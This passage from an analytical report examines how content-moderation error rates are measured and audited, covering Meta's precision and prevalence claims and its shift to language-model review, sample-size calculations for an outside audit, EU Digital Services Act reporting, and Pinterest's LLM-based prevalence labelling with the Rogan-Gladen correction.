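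When the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose on both Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, Meta attributed the rise to "real world events". Outsiders cannot check whether that was the cause or whether the labelling had changed. Meta could provide better evidence by having newly trained reviewers label an old sample without seeing the original labels, and publishing both results. Any difference would come from the labelling, since the posts would be the same.

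Retraining reviewers could change the precision figures as well. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's reviewers judged up to 13 of every 100 sampled Instagram removals to be mistakes. If retrained reviewers had found violations in five of those 13, precision would have risen to 92% without Instagram changing any decisions. Meta has not indicated that this happened, but its published explanations do not rule it out. Nor has Meta indicated whether the same people label the samples for both metrics.

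Language models may now be changing the labels too. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the overview of the next report, Meta mentions language models only for enforcing the rules. It credits them with closing gaps that let nudity through on Facebook, where its prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta does not say there whether people or AI labelled the samples behind those figures.

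The fall in the prevalence of nudity is reasonable evidence that less of it got through if people labelled the sample. If a language model labelled it, that model may have missed some of the same posts as the model that enforces the rules, and prevalence may have fallen less than the figures suggest. Meta would need to disclose what share of the sample AI labelled, and how often people who had not seen the AI's labels agreed with them.

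### Language models replace human reviewers

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for content enforcement. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted AI to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, also put the AI share at half, but the 90% in that headline refers to staff, which is a larger claim than 90% of some tasks.

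According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares its AI systems' decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys a system only after it has consistently done better than current methods. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught more than twice as much violating content as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also says that user reports of accounts impersonating celebrities fell by 80%, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy because users may stop reporting for other reasons.

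Meta's broadest claim is that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. It repeated these figures when employees criticised the change in the Guardian on 25 November 2026. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their objections. The employees said the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that break no rule. They also said that some teams had shrunk by half and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

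Both accounts could be true. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people do on the 90% of posts in major languages, and 50% more on the other 10%, it makes 13% fewer overall. Employees who handle complaints would see many failures in the smaller languages even though the company's average had improved. They can learn from complaints that a type of mistake exists, but not how common it is. The published precision figures did not fall as Meta handed more of its reviewing to AI, which counts a little against a general collapse. But the figures are too broad to rule out serious problems in particular languages or policies.

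The 13% is also hard to interpret without knowing what Meta counted as a mistake. If a mistake means a wrongful removal, and 10% of people's removals are wrong, then 8.7% of the AI's would be. A tester would need about 6,200 removals by each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at a 5% significance level. Giving the same posts to both would usually require fewer removals.

The claim also depends on who judged which decisions were correct. According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on past decisions by human reviewers in appeals. If people with the same training and habits as those reviewers supplied the reference labels, they may have shared the AI's mistakes and marked them as correct. Insiders told the Financial Times that Meta's performance metrics were insufficient, which Meta denies.

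For outsiders to check the claim, Meta would have to publish how it chose the test posts, how many there were in each language and policy area, and who supplied the reference labels. It would also have to say whether those people could see the AI's or the first reviewer's decision. The most useful result would be a count of the posts that the AI and the first reviewer both got right, both got wrong, or only one got right, with wrongful removals and missed violations counted separately. Outsiders could then recalculate the 13% and the 10%, and see whether either could be due to chance.

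Meta would also have to identify the model it tested. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the tests behind the two figures have taken place since March, and that Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. If Gemini produced the results, they are a poor guide to Muse Spark's accuracy.

Precision counts pieces of content, so even complete results for posts would not show how many account bans are wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that AI has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that often the only way to appeal is through more AI. But Meta tells users that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

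### Meta's method and a comparison audit

Meta does not publish a list of its removals, or a cryptographic hash of one, before drawing its samples, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the sample came from a complete list or that the decisions in it are the original ones.

Meta also draws the sample. It describes the samples as representative and covering multiple languages, but does not disclose their size or each removal's chance of being selected. It also acknowledges that the metric covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions. If the metric covered 80% of actions and found 91% of them correct, but only 80% of the remaining actions were correct, overall precision would be 88.8%, below the "more than 90%" that Meta could accurately claim for the removals it measured.

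Meta also chooses the labellers, and does not describe their training, employer or error rate. It does not say whether they label posts without knowing Meta's decision, which would require mixing removed posts with posts that stayed up. Labellers who work for Meta may hesitate to overrule it, though no published evidence shows that they do.

Readers cannot tell from what Meta publishes whether it measured precision carefully. The figures may still be accurate, since Meta admits that one removal in ten is a mistake and could have chosen a more flattering number if it were inventing its results.

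### An outside audit of the 90% claim

An outside auditor could test the claim that more than 90% of Facebook's removals in a particular quarter were correct. Meta would first commit to a list of every removal, with its date, language and policy, and whether software or a person made the decision. The number of entries should match the removal total that Meta publishes. The auditor could also collect removal notices from users and check that the removed posts appear on the list.

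Posts that Meta later restored would have to stay on the list of removed posts that the auditor samples from. Otherwise Meta could raise its precision figure by dropping the mistakes that users had already caught through appeals. The auditor would probably have to exclude child abuse images, which outside reviewers cannot lawfully handle in many countries, and limit the conclusion to the remaining content.

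The auditor would then draw removals at random and mix them with decoys, which are posts that Facebook left up. Posts that users reported or that the classifier nearly removed would make better decoys than random posts, nearly all of which are obviously harmless and so easier to tell apart from the removals. The auditor would leave the decoys out when calculating precision.

Suppose the true precision is 92%, the auditor wants a risk limit of 5%, and Meta wants an 80% chance of passing. If precision were exactly 90%, the share of correct removals in a sample of *n* would typically vary by √(0.9 × 0.1/*n*), or 0.3/√*n*. To keep the chance of a false confirmation to 5%, the auditor has to set the pass mark at 90% plus 1.645 times that amount.

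At a true precision of 92%, the typical variation is √(0.92 × 0.08/*n*), or about 0.271/√*n*. The sample has an 80% chance of passing if the mark is 0.842 times that distance below 92%. Both conditions hold when

0.90 + 1.645 × 0.3/√*n* = 0.92 − 0.842 × 0.271/√*n*,

which gives √*n* = 0.722/0.02 ≈ 36.1, and *n* ≈ 1,300.

This uses the normal approximation to the binomial formula. With the exact formula, the auditor could draw 1,301 removals and confirm the claim if the reviewers found at most 112 mistakes, a sample precision of at least 91.4%. A platform with a true precision of 90% or less would pass at most 5% of the time, and one with 92% would pass about 81%.

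The same calculation for other levels of precision shows how quickly the work grows near the limit:

| True precision | Removals needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 180 |
| 93% | about 560 |
| 92% | about 1,300 |
| 91% | about 5,400 |
| 90.5% | about 22,000 |

Meta's latest precision figure for Instagram is around 92%, so checking 1,300 removals there would be sensible. For Facebook, at around 91%, the auditor would need to check about 5,400. If the auditor checked only 1,301, Facebook would fail about two times in three even if its figure were exactly right.

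The betting test from election audits would let the auditor stop early. Each correct removal would multiply the stake by 0.92/0.90, and each mistake by 0.08/0.10, until the stake reached $20. At a true precision of 92%, this would take about 1,270 removals on average, although some audits would need more than 3,000. The auditor and Meta would have to agree on a maximum number of removals to check, and the claim would remain unconfirmed if the stake had not reached $20 by then.

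Neither test would establish the precision of removals for a particular policy. If violence and incitement accounted for 2% of removals, a sample of 1,301 would contain about 26 removals under that policy. To confirm the 90% claim for that policy, an auditor would have to sample about 1,300 more removals, all made under it, again assuming a true precision of 92%. Checking AI and human decisions separately would also require a sample of each.

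These numbers assume that the reviewers are always right. If they might be wrong on 1% of the removals, and the auditor does not assume that their errors are independent of Meta's, then under the formula from the previous section the auditor must show that the discrepancy rate is below 9% instead of 10%. Even if the reviewers' mistakes cancelled out, leaving the discrepancy rate at 8%, the sample would have to grow from 1,300 to about 4,900. If the reviewers might be wrong on 2%, the limit would fall to 8%, and no sample would be large enough to confirm the claim reliably.

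## European Union rules on reporting the error rates of automated moderation

Meta chose to publish its precision figures, but the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. The Act has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 15(1)(e), transparency reports must include indicators of how accurate a platform's moderation software is and of its "possible rate of error". Most platforms must report once a year. Very large ones, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break the indicators down by official EU language.

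### What platforms have to report

The Act does not define accuracy, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides more specific reporting templates, which platforms have had to use since July 2025. One is a spreadsheet with fields for accuracy, precision and recall, which platforms fill in separately for each moderation system, such as each classifier. In a second form, platforms can use up to 5,000 characters to explain how they calculated these figures.

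The instructions for these fields do not specify what sample to use, who or what should supply the reference labels, or what confidence level to report. A platform must describe its method but can choose it freely. For example, it could measure precision on 200 posts or 200,000, take its reference labels from lawyers, crowdworkers or another language model, and publish the result without a margin of error.

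The instructions also call for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", which makes little sense if read literally. A platform that tested only the posts its software had removed would find no missed violations, because those are still up. Recall would be 100%, and accuracy would equal precision. A meaningful recall figure has to include posts that the software left up, and the instructions do not specify which ones.

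Davy, a former data scientist on the safety team of the design company Canva, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the Act mostly makes platforms count things, such as removals and complaints, when it should make them judge whether their decisions were right. He calls the accuracy figures published so far "essentially meaningless". The implementing regulation names precision and recall and asks for a measure of users' exposure to violating content, but it does not specify how platforms should measure any of them. Davy therefore understates the regulation a little when he says that it did not touch the definitions of metrics.

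### The case for precision and recall

A year before the Commission adopted the templates, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argued that the Act's "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. Their technical reason is that accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is as uninformative as the overall error rate when violations are rare. They tested a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords on 1.7 million comments from news sites. People had labelled 5.9% of them toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, even though it caught only a third of the toxic comments and 42% of the comments it removed were harmless.

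Wei and colleagues base their legal argument on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Low precision means a platform is removing lawful or permitted posts, which interferes with freedom of expression. Low recall means it is leaving up content such as hate speech, which affects the right to non-discrimination. They want platforms to report precision and recall separately, because a combined score would hide which right was affected. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so the labelling must not cost too much.

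The argument that "accuracy" can have this meaning relies on the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, and on the expert guidelines that inspired it. A footnote in the guidelines says that accuracy may not be the most appropriate metric for every application. This is weak support for reading two specific metrics into a different law, but the Commission's templates have since settled the point by requiring all three.

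The templates did not settle two other questions that Wei and colleagues raised. The first is whether a platform should judge posts against the law or against its own rules. Its own rules are easier to apply because it has already turned them into instructions for moderators, whereas a court may have to decide some borderline cases of illegality. The second is whether to measure recall over everything visible on the platform or only over posts that users had reported. The second option would leave out violations that nobody reported.

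### Why recall is hard to estimate

Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000 posts, 900 of which violate the rules, and leaves up 999,000, 300 of which also violate them. Its precision is 90% (900 of 1,000) and its recall is 75% (900 of 1,200).

An auditor can check precision by reading all 1,000 removals. To estimate recall, the auditor has to find out how many violations remain among the other 999,000 posts. A random sample of 3,000 of them will contain 0.9 violations on average, and there is a 41% chance that it will contain none. The auditor's best estimate of recall would then be 100%. But by the formula in the first section, a clean sample of 3,000 has a 95% upper bound of about 0.1%, or 997 missed violations, so recall could be as low as

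900 / (900 + 997) = 47%.

If the sample contains one violation, the estimates are 333 missed posts and 73% recall, close to the true values. But the upper bound on missed posts rises to about 1,580, so recall could be as low as 36%.

Wei and colleagues calculate how many posts an auditor has to label to estimate the share of violations to within a fifth of its true value, at 95% confidence. The auditor needs 1,532 labels if 5.9% of the posts are violations, and 95,941 if 0.1% are. In the example, where the share is 0.03%, the auditor would have to label about 240,000 posts, even after correcting for the sample being nearly a quarter of the batch.

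Reviewers' mistakes affect estimates of recall more than estimates of precision. If reviewers wrongly label just 0.1% of harmless posts as violating, they would find about 1,000 false violations among the 999,000 posts, in addition to the 300 real ones. Even if they read every post, they would put recall at 41% instead of 75%. An auditor should therefore have a second person check every violation that a reviewer finds among the posts left up. This takes little work because there will be few of them, but it will not catch violations that the first reviewer missed.

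### Sampling by classifier score

Wei and colleagues reduce the work with stratified sampling, which divides the posts into groups and samples each group separately. A classifier gives every post left up a score for how likely it is to be a violation, and the auditor groups posts with similar scores. People then label a random sample from each group. If group *h* contains *N*ₕ of the *N* posts, and a share *p*ₕ of its sampled posts are violations, the estimated share of violations among all *N* posts is

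Σ (*N*ₕ / *N*) × *p*ₕ.

As with the invoices, the weights correct for sampling suspicious posts more heavily, so a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it.

The auditor gets the most precise estimate by sampling each group in proportion to *N*ₕ × √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), which favours groups that are large or mixed. Nobody knows *p*ₕ beforehand, so Wei and colleagues label a small pilot sample in each group and use the results to decide where to label more.

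Suppose the classifier gives high scores to 9,000 of the 999,000 posts, and these include 270 of the 300 violations. The other 30 are among the 990,000 posts with low scores. Of the 3,000 available labels, the rule assigns about 660 to the high-scoring posts and 2,340 to the rest. The auditor would typically find about 20 violations among the 660. Each represents 13.6 posts, so the auditor would estimate 273 missed violations and a recall of 77%.

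Using the scores reduces the typical error in the estimated number of missed violations from about 316, with a plain random sample, to about 126. Without the scores, the auditor would have to read about 18,000 posts to do as well. The estimate is still badly wrong in about 7% of audits, when the sample includes a violation from the low-scoring posts. Each such violation counts as 423 in the estimate, so estimated recall drops to around 56%.

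As with the missed scams in the section on financial audits, the scores help much less with guaranteeing a minimum recall than with estimating recall. Even if the auditor finds no violations in the sample of 2,340 low-scoring posts, there could still be about 1,270 among all 990,000 low-scoring posts, so the auditor could not rule out a recall of 37%. If the auditor instead read all 9,000 high-scoring posts and 30,000 low-scoring ones, and found one violation among the 30,000, that would show recall to be at least 68%. A plain random sample of 39,000 posts would typically show at least 64%, so the scores add only four percentage points. A regulator can get a rough estimate of recall this way with fairly few labels, but needs a great many to hold a platform to a minimum.

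Wei and colleagues' simulation used the comments that the keyword filter had left up, of which 4.1% were toxic. Estimating this share to within a fifth of its value took 2,247 labels with random sampling, but about 940 when the comments were divided into eight groups using scores from the language model RoBERTa. With scores from a much simpler model that only looked at individual words, it took about 1,240. Violations on a large platform are usually far rarer than 4.1%, so a pilot sample would find fewer of them to guide the rest of the labelling.

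### Personal attacks on Reddit

To try the method on a real platform, Wei and colleagues estimated how many personal attacks moderators missed in six communities on the discussion site Reddit in December 2022. They labelled 50 comments in each of eight score groups, or 400 per community:

| Community | Personal attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
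| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.8% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.7% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 0.9% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.1% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.65% | 84% |

The recall figures are upper limits because the researchers could not see the removed comments and assumed that all of them were personal attacks. This probably matters most for r/legaladvice, whose moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only a quarter of the removals there were for personal attacks, recall would be 58%. The low figures are more reliable, since recall in r/politics would be about 10% even if every removal had been for a personal attack.

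The confidence intervals look too narrow. For r/legaladvice, Wei and colleagues give a range of 1.25% to 1.75% for the share of personal attacks, based on six attacks in 400 comments. Yet they calculate that estimating this share to within a fifth of its true value would take more than 5,000 labels. An ordinary 95% interval for six in 400 runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%, which would widen the range for recall from 81–86% to roughly 72–94%. Stratification should narrow this somewhat, but probably not enough to justify the published range.

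The labels were uncertain too. A second person labelled 100 of the comments and agreed with the first on 96. By the reasoning in the section on injury records, the two labellers' average error rate on those comments was at least 2%, which is higher than the share of attacks the study reports for r/legaladvice.

The labelling in the study took little time, at about 600 comments an hour, or about 40 minutes for each community. The study also shows a gap in the law. The Act requires accuracy figures only for automated means, but Reddit's records did not show whether software or a person had removed each comment. Wei and colleagues suggest extending the requirement to a platform's moderation as a whole.

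### The first standardised reports

Platforms published the first reports using the new templates in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Nearly all the accuracy and precision figures are high, while recall ranges from 95% or more on Snapchat and X to almost zero on YouTube.

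The three figures can also be used to work out what kind of posts a platform tested. Let *A* be accuracy, *P* precision and *R* recall, and let *v* be the share of violating posts in the test set. The software missed *v*(1 − *R*) of the posts and wrongly removed *vR*(1/*P* − 1). Together these are all its errors, 1 − *A*, so

*v* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*).

The last column of this table applies the formula to the reported figures:

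| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
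| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Snapchat's figures cannot all come from the same posts, because 94% precision and 95% recall would mean an accuracy of at least about 90%. They might be averages over several classifiers, which need not be consistent with each other. The same could be true of other platforms, and YouTube reported ranges instead of single values, so the last column is only a rough guide.

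Even so, Facebook's figures are consistent with a sample of ordinary posts, in which violations are rare, while TikTok's suggest a set of posts that were nearly all violations. Facebook's recall of 52% may come from a harder test than TikTok's 93.8%, so comparing the two gives little indication of which platform catches more violations. Facebook's figure also doesn't show whether Meta's January 2025 changes let more harmful posts through, because there is no comparable figure from before the changes.

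### TikTok's changing definition of accuracy

According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that its automated systems had acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, the same figure it gave for recall. This match is a second sign that the recall figure may be the share of violating content removed by software instead of by people. If so, it measures how much of the work TikTok has automated, and a scam that neither the software nor a moderator noticed would not count against it. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in those six months. For the first half of 2026, Social Media Today reports about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them automated.

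TikTok also reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If that rate applied to 93.8% of the 112 million removals, about 2.5 million were mistakes.

TikTok's earlier reports each gave a single, higher figure for the accuracy of its automated moderation. The figure was 99.1% for the second half of 2024 (TikTok, 2025), and TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Six months later, under the new template, TikTok reported 91.8%. The software's error rate is unlikely to have risen tenfold in half a year, so TikTok probably changed what it was measuring.

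In its first report under the Act, TikTok (2023) said it considered the outcomes of users' appeals the relevant measure of its automated moderation. A rate calculated that way counts every unappealed removal as correct. If 2.4% of TikTok's removals were wrong, and users successfully appealed a third of those, only 0.8% of removals would be overturned, and accuracy would appear to be 99.2%. TikTok may have used another method by 2025, but this one would account for the whole difference between its old accuracy figure and its new precision figure.

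### Reports that do not match the database

The Act also requires platforms to send the Commission a "statement of reasons" for each decision to remove or restrict content. The Commission publishes these statements in its Transparency Database, which is the closest thing in EU law to the list of machine records that an auditor needs. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the categories in the transparency reports and the database now match, so anyone can check one against the other.

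Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million statements in the database with the platforms' own reports. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, Facebook's totals were fairly close, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. TikTok had 169 million in the database and 259 million in its report. YouTube, excluding ads, had 170,000 in the database and 30 million in its report. X reported 21 million such actions but had sent no statements about them to the database. An election auditor who found discrepancies this large would investigate them before sampling any ballots.

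The labels for automation also conflict. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, although the statements record decisions made on the day the posts appeared. An auditor would need to separate the software's decisions from those of moderators to check the figures that Article 15(1)(e) requires, and could not do so using the database.

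Accuracy figures broken down by language should show whether software works worse in smaller languages, as Meta's employees have claimed. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Figures by policy are also hard to get. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a study by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Snapchat had put 91% of its own-initiative decisions in an unclear "other" category, and Facebook 70%.

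Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check each report against the template before publication, and that platforms register a cryptographic hash of the files they submit. These steps would not be enough for an auditor, who cannot trace the reports' totals or the database's statements to particular posts. A platform would also have to register a hash of its records for each item, including posts it left up, which never appear in the database.

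### What the yearly audits cover

Article 37 of the Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must publish the report within three months of receiving it, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The accounting firm KPMG counts 19 services that had to be audited in the first year and six more in the second, two of which had not published an audit report by December 2025.

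These auditors assess whether a platform has complied with the Act. Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which sets the rules for their work, requires a "reasonable" level of assurance, an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Unlike a risk limit of 5%, this level has no fixed percentage. It applies to the auditor's conclusion about compliance, not to a classifier's error rate.

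An auditor could check Facebook's 52% recall figure by confirming that Meta has a documented method and followed it, or by recalculating the figure from Meta's own labels. Either check might be enough to conclude that Meta had published the indicator the law requires. But to find out whether 52% is right, the auditor would have to draw a new sample of posts, including ones left up, and have independent people label them. The wording of Article 15(1)(e) does not make a platform's compliance depend on the result of such a test.

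Davy finds that the first audit reports barely address how to measure whether moderation works, and that audit and risk reports rarely contain metrics that would let outsiders judge it. He is more hopeful about Article 40, which gives approved researchers access to platforms' internal data to study risks to society and what platforms do about them. Researchers could request measurements that platforms do not publish. They could perhaps also request a random sample of posts with the software's labels and relabel them, which would be a comparison audit if the platform had committed to its records first.

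### Appeals and overturned decisions

Users can challenge a moderation decision with the platform and then take it to an independent dispute settlement body. The resulting figures look like error rates. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. At Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, more than three-quarters of decisions went against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

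Neither number is an error rate, because the people who complain are not a random sample of the people affected. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 6% of the people whose posts it wrongly removed take the case to a dispute body, and 0.2% of the others do, the body receives 6,000 justified complaints and 1,800 unjustified ones. If it decides every case correctly, it overturns 77% of the removals it reviews, even though only 10% of all removals were wrong.

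The platform could use the same results to look much better than it is, by reporting that the 6,000 overturned decisions are only 0.6% of its million removals. That figure and the 77% that critics could quote are both arithmetically correct.

The Appeals Centre's figure has other problems as a measure of mistakes. Some of its rulings went in the user's favour because the platform did not send the content, so nobody judged whether the original decision was correct. The cases also include both posts that platforms removed and posts they left up, such as hate speech that a user had reported, so a single rate combines false positives with false negatives.

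Changes in appeals can still be a useful warning. Davy gives the example of late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was removing more harmless posts. These figures do not show how many more, because most people never appeal and some groups appeal more readily than others. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook recommended publishing reversal rates, but not as the only public measure of accuracy.

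Dispute bodies could help produce a real error rate because they already employ people who apply platforms' rules independently. A regulator could have them review a random sample of unchallenged decisions, mixed in with the disputed cases so that reviewers could not tell them apart.

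## Pinterest's measurement of violating content with a language model

The audits above need people to read thousands of posts, or hundreds of thousands when violations are rare. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a language model for most of this reading and has people check the model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which Pinterest had by then run daily for over a year. The system estimates prevalence, which here means the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy.

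This figure describes what users still see after moderation, so it is not an error rate for the software that removes content. The comparison audit checks the language model's labels (the machine records) against reference labels from people who read some of the same items.

### The daily sample

Each day Pinterest draws a sample from all the items that had at least one view. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

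*C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε),

where *C* is its number of views and *s* is a risk score from the models that enforce the rules. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk count, and ε is a tiny constant. With both exponents at 1, an item with a score of 0.5 is ten times as likely to be drawn as an equally popular item with a score of 0.05. Pinterest then weights each label to undo this, as the financial auditors did with suspicious invoices.

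Pinterest labels about 50,000, 100,000 and 10,000 items a day in three policy areas that it does not name. Using the risk score raised the share of violating items in these samples by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, respectively. Pinterest calculates that samples of this size let it detect weekly changes in prevalence of between 5% and 6.5% of the usual level.

Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate. When Pinterest made the simulated risk scores much less accurate, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate remained right on average.

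### The model's labels and the people who check them

For each sampled item, the language model receives the image or video frames, the accompanying text and an expert-reviewed policy description. It returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. The risk scores help choose the sample but never serve as labels. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) explains that measuring prevalence with the signals used for enforcement risks "grading our own homework". A violation that scored low enough to stay up would also be measured as harmless. A separate language model avoids this, although it may still make some of the same mistakes as the enforcement models.

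Pinterest's policy experts label a "gold set" of examples, and the model must meet a minimum standard on it. The company also compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and launches the metric only if the differences are within limits set for that policy. After launch, people label a random subsample of the daily items, and Pinterest retests the model whenever it refreshes the gold set.

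Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with the model costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times faster. They also report a 95% reduction in the cost per thousand labels, a factor of 20. The companion paper, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026), reports that costs fell by a factor of more than 30 and turnaround time by a factor of 10. It compares the model with three human labels per item, which may explain much of the difference.

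Other measurements at Pinterest now depend on the model's labels. Xu and colleagues use them as the "reference standard" to validate a cheaper method that estimates prevalence in product experiments from risk scores alone. Comparing the method with the labels cannot reveal mistakes in the labels themselves.

### Models, panels and people

Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 score within about 0.5%, and conclude that it performs on par with them. The same two numbers appear in Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 on adult content. Those results also show that GPT-4.1's false positive rate was 20 percentage points higher than a single non-expert reviewer's, and its recall 9 points higher. The two differences nearly cancelled out in the F1 score because the gold set contains similar numbers of violating and harmless items.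 They would not cancel out in a measurement of rare content, where nearly every item is harmless.

The prompt has a large effect on both the false positive rate and recall. With a prompt designed to minimise false positives, GPT-5 had a false positive rate 0.5 points lower than the single reviewer's, but its recall was 10.3 points lower. With a "balanced" prompt, its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher than the reviewer's and its recall was 13.5 points higher.

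Pinterest later tested newer models in two policy areas. This table shows how far each labeller was above or below a single trained reviewer, in percentage points:

| Labeller | Recall, area A | False positive rate, area A | Recall, area B | False positive rate, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
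| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three models | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The panel of models performed nearly as well as a single human reviewer, but the majority vote of three people did better than either. The models also differ widely. Switching from Claude to Gemini in area A would have raised recall by 18 points and the false positive rate by 6 points, which could look like a surge in violating content.

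Adding more models to a panel helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

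3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

On a set of safety-related comparisons, the three models' majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average single model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that had each been answered by 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even when they all agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. Neither experiment involved moderation, but both suggest that agreement between models is a poor substitute for checking them against people.

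### How false positives inflate a rare category

Let θ be the true prevalence, *r* the language model's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The model labels a view as violating either because the item violates the policy and the model catches it, or because the item is harmless and the model gets it wrong. The measured prevalence is therefore

θ(measured) = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

Suppose that true prevalence is 0.1%, and that the model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Of a million views, 1,000 are of violating items, and the model correctly labels 900 of them. It also wrongly labels 999 of the 999,000 harmless views as violating. The total is 1,899 views labelled as violating, which gives an estimated prevalence of 0.19%, nearly double the true figure.

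The same model would be fairly accurate for a common category. If the true prevalence were 10%, its estimate would be about 9.1%, slightly too low because missed violations would outnumber false positives.

False positives also make progress look smaller than it is. If Pinterest halved the true prevalence from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured figure would fall only 24%, from 0.19% to 0.145%, because the model would still mislabel as many harmless views as before.

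### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the auditor knows the model's recall and false positive rate, rearranging the equation gives the true prevalence:

θ = (θ(measured) − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction mentioned in the section on injury records. For the example above, the formula gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, which is the correct rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when *r* equals *f*, because the labels then carry no information about which items violate the rule.

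The auditor has to estimate both rates from items that people have labelled. For rare content, the false positive rate *f* is much harder to estimate precisely enough than recall. An estimate of recall from 100 violating items would typically be off by 3 points, which would shift the corrected prevalence by only about 0.003 points. An estimate of *f* from 10,000 harmless items would typically be off by only about 0.03 points, but this would shift the corrected prevalence by slightly more than 0.03 points, or about a third of the true prevalence.

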